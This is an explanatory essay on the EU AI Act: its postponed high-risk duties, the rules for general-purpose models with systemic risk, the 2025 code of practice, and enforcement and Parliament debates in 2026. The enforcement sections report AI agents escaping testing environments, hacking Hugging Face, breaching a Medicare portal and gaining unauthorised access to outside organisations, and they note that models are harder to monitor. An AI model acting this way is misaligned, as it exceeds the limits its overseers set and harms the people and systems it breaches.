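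The duties for high-risk systems with listed uses now start sixteen months later than first planned, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products start twelve months later. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to its own finding that technical standards and other support were ready, with the two new dates as deadlines. The adopted law has only the fixed dates, so companies know when the duties begin, and slow work on standards cannot by itself postpone them again.

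In its press release on the vote, the European Parliament said the delay was to make sure that "the necessary standards and support measures are in place". The Act requires providers to manage risks and use suitable data, for example, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Without those standards, a company has to guess what an inspector will accept, and a wrong guess does the most harm to a small company. Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn both warned in March 2024 that unclear rules would burden smaller firms.

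The two rapporteurs for the omnibus gave different reasons for it. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, spoke of legal certainty and of "preserving the AI Act's architecture". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and presented the change as a cut in red tape. People who value the original requirements have reason to be wary of Kokalari's argument, because it could justify lighter rules at any time, while McNamara's justifies a delay only until the standards exist.

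The delay mainly harms the people whom high-risk systems assess, such as the job applicants Benifei mentioned in his March 2024 speech. Existing laws against discrimination still protect them, but the Act's own checks will now start in December 2027. The delay also benefits companies that waited over those that spent money early to prepare for August 2026.

Article 111, as first published, exempted most high-risk systems already on the market by 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. If that cut-off moves with the start date, another drawback of the delay is that more systems will be exempt. On balance, there was still a good case for some delay, because duties protect few people when nobody knows how to fulfil them, though it would have been better to have the standards ready on time.

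The omnibus did more than postpone. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, an official summary, lists several other changes:

- AI in machinery has to comply only with the safety rules for that sector, which must offer equivalent protection.
- A function that merely assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as a high-risk safety component, if its failure would endanger nobody.
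- Providers may process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, including in systems that are not high-risk.
- Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required.

The amendment also gave providers four more months to add machine-readable labels to AI-generated content if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

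The law became stricter in one respect. It now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Providers may not sell such systems in the EU unless they build in adequate safeguards against this use, and the ban also covers people who use them for that purpose. McNamara said Parliament had fought for the ban. It has applied since 2 December 2026, and the European Commission now counts nine banned practices instead of eight.

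## What MEPs said the Act does and does not do about advanced AI

None of the Act's nine bans depends on how capable an AI model is. The Act covers the most capable models in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) records 28 MEPs speaking on the substance of the law in the debate of 12 March 2024. Five of them mentioned its rules for powerful models, at least twelve raised biometrics or surveillance, and even more talked about innovation or competitiveness.

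### Powerful models in the March 2024 debate

Dragoş Tudorache was the only speaker to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. He said that the world had not yet seen the full power of AI and that AGI was "something we need to prepare for". He said an AI more intelligent than a human would open infinite possibilities but would also raise ethical, moral "and yes, even existential questions". He called the Act "a first answer" to them and wanted governance to be ready for "quantum leaps" in what AI can do.

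Closing the debate, Tudorache asked whether the negotiators had done enough to secure the law for the future, given how fast AI develops. He answered this and other questions with "absolutely, yes". That is compatible with calling the Act "a first answer" if he meant that the EU can update the law, which is partly true. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the computing threshold for the strictest rules unless Parliament or the Council objects. But "a first answer" was the more accurate description, because a new kind of duty, such as a licence, would need a new law, and even the Digital Omnibus, which mostly postponed existing duties, took eight months.

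Brando Benifei said the safety of the most powerful models was one of the fundamental issues in the talks with the governments, and that Parliament had held firm on it because citizens and European companies needed answers. France, Germany and Italy had asked for voluntary codes, but the Act has binding rules, which supports his claim that Parliament held firm.

Commissioner Thierry Breton told members that an AI law without measures on large general-purpose models would not have been effective. He described simple transparency measures for all such models and stricter requirements for powerful ones with potential systemic effects on the EU's single market. He argued that this two-tier approach dealt with systemic risk without overburdening developers. He called the rules an initiative of Parliament, which somewhat overstated its role, because the Council's version of December 2022 already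 covered general-purpose systems, although it left their exact requirements to a later decision.

Kim van Sparrentak was glad that the EU now had binding rules "including for ChatGPT", but regretted that the second tier was so narrow. She wanted tests to be compulsory for every large language model and image generator, "instead of only the largest ones". Petar Vitanov listed the inclusion of foundation models (an older name for general-purpose models) among Parliament's achievements.

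Sergey Lagodinsky called the Act a "timely attempt to control the future developments before they control us". He probably meant this more broadly than as a warning about AI escaping human control, since he had just said that societies must steer innovation before it makes them obsolete.

In written statements, Carlos Zorrinho welcomed scientific and practical scrutiny of general-purpose models, and Robert Hajšel warned of a possibly uncontrollable influence of AI, though his example was deepfakes. Nobody argued that the rules on powerful models were too strict, but Dita Charanzová warned against holding AI back out of fear, saying "there are risks with every innovation". Kosma Złotowski, speaking for the European Conservatives and Reformists, counted an exemption for research and development among his group's successes. That exemption received little attention in 2024 but became important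 two years later.

### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves.

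The Act does not mention AGI or human extinction. Recital 110 comes closest to Tudorache's existential questions. It lists, among the risks that need attention, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model may pursue something its makers did not want. It also lists help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital guides the interpretation of the articles but creates no duty by itself.

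Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction.

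Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Its provider would have no duty under the Act's general-purpose rules to test it for systemic risk, a gap that Van Sparrentak regretted.

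Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four main duties:

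- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

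The article does not specify how much risk may remain after a provider has tried to reduce it.

### What the Act leaves out

Besides national security, Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, the exemption Złotowski welcomed. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

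A company could therefore use its strongest model to develop the next one and have good arguments that the duties did not yet apply. This is a serious gap for someone worried about AGI, because a dangerous model could do harm before anyone sells it.

The Act does not require a licence to train or release a model of any size, and it sets no limit on computing power or capability. Software that ranks job applicants must go through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before it is sold, but a general-purpose model does not need one, even if its provider reports a systemic risk. The Act also does not set up a general system of compensation for people harmed by a model.

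Lagodinsky's word "control" is therefore too strong. The Act requires companies to look for dangers and gives a public authority the right to step in, but companies still decide whether to build more powerful models. This was defensible in 2024, because a licensing office would have needed reliable tests of danger, and the science of testing was young. It becomes less defensible if capabilities grow faster than the authority can examine them.

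### The code of practice of 2025

Article 55 states its duties briefly, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell them out. Independent experts drafted the first code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

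The safety and security chapter requires signatories that provide models with systemic risk to examine each one for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies therefore have to assess the control problem that the recital raised. They also have to give the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent outside evaluators.

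Deadlines for first incident reports range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. The deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model is five days.

The chapter's main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. The AI Office can criticise the criteria, but a cautious company and a bold one can both follow the code and reach different decisions about similar models.

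### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the March 2024 debate, Juan Fernando López Aguilar hoped that the AI Office would grow into an agency able to impose obligations on the technology giants.

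The Commission first used these powers in August, shortly after a series of incidents at AI companies, when it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers "to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models.

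In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

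Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape from testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company can point to the exemption for testing before release. The Commission can answer that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act excluded everything before release. Article 2 does keep testing "in real world conditions" inside the law, but that phrase describes planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly.

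If a model was already on sale in the EU, it is hard to see why further testing would free its provider from the duty to reduce risks. The exemption for testing is a much stronger defence when nobody outside the company had yet used the model.

The Commission asked both companies for more details in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answers matter for detecting loss of control early.

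Three civil society organisations thought the Commission should go further. In an open letter with MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, they asked EU leaders to back full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

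### Whether the threshold still finds the right models

The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's capabilities. Better algorithms need less computing power for the same result, so over time more capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 3 × 10^23 two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 achieved results comparable to those of leading closed models at the time. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of 10^25.

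A small model does not become a systemic risk by matching an older large one, because the Act compares it with the most advanced models. But a fixed ability, such as helping someone to make a weapon, stays dangerous even when more advanced models exist. The compute threshold is still useful as an easy first filter, since a company can calculate a model's training compute before training ends. It is a poor measure of danger, and the Commission will probably need to designate more models based on what they can do. Compute figures come largely from the companies, which strengthens the open letter's case for independent checks.

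### Parliament's debate and resolution in autumn 2026

MEPs debated global AI governance in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026, and powerful models were by then a main subject. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes broad support for cooperation with the United States and China. Several members compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Lagodinsky called for "a strategic AI restraint treaty, like we used to create for arms control", with binding rules for both countries.

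In March 2024, Axel Voss worried that the EU might become the world's parking-ticket authority. He later proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted incident notification, liability, and mandatory testing of AI systems before they enter the market. Such testing could go well beyond what the Act requires of general-purpose models.

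Greens and Socialists opposed leaving the rules to AI companies. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to warnings about advanced AI from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, rejected self-regulation and called for a global forum with the United States and China. The S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, a statement for the debate, begins with an OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian government's Medicare data portal in June.

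Arba Kokalari, who belongs to the same centre-right group as Voss, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet". She said they were demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. She argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Lagodinsky replied that growing hacking capabilities and agents escaping from tests were reasons for stronger safeguards.

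Kokalari has a point about influence, since a country with leading companies has more to offer in a negotiation. Her argument is less convincing as a case against the Act's strictest model rules, which cover a small number of providers, mostly American, and apply to any company that sells in the EU. Relaxing them would do little for a European start-up whose models are far below the threshold for those rules.

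Members also clashed over compensation. The Commission had withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, which critics said would have made it easier for victims to claim damages. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on resistance in the Council and said that the AI Act and the revised law on defective products already covered some aspects of liability. Benifei had told the news site Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Van Sparrentak wanted the same liability standard for AI as for phone chargers, whose manufacturers have to pay if one explodes. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the groups supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided over bringing the rules back.

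On 12 November Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Emmanouil Kefalogiannis of the European People's Party drafted it for the constitutional affairs committee. An international convention on AI was already a topic at the committee's April meeting with national parliamentarians, according to the European Parliament's announcement, *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

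Most of the resolution concerns elections and the use of AI in public institutions. MEPs insisted that AI must never replace human political responsibility and proposed an "AI observatory" to help Parliament's committees evaluate AI laws. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) also reports that they called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. MEPs added that safeguards should not unnecessarily hamper innovation or competitiveness.

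The nuclear model implies limits on who may possess a technology and inspections to enforce them. The AI Act sets no comparable limit for powerful models. The nuclear model is harder to apply to AI because inspectors can count and weigh uranium, whereas anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. Large computing centres are easier to find, but more efficient algorithms make them a less reliable sign of what a model can do.

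The resolution binds neither the Commission nor the member states. Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss them with the US Congress after the November midterm elections, but expected it to take time.
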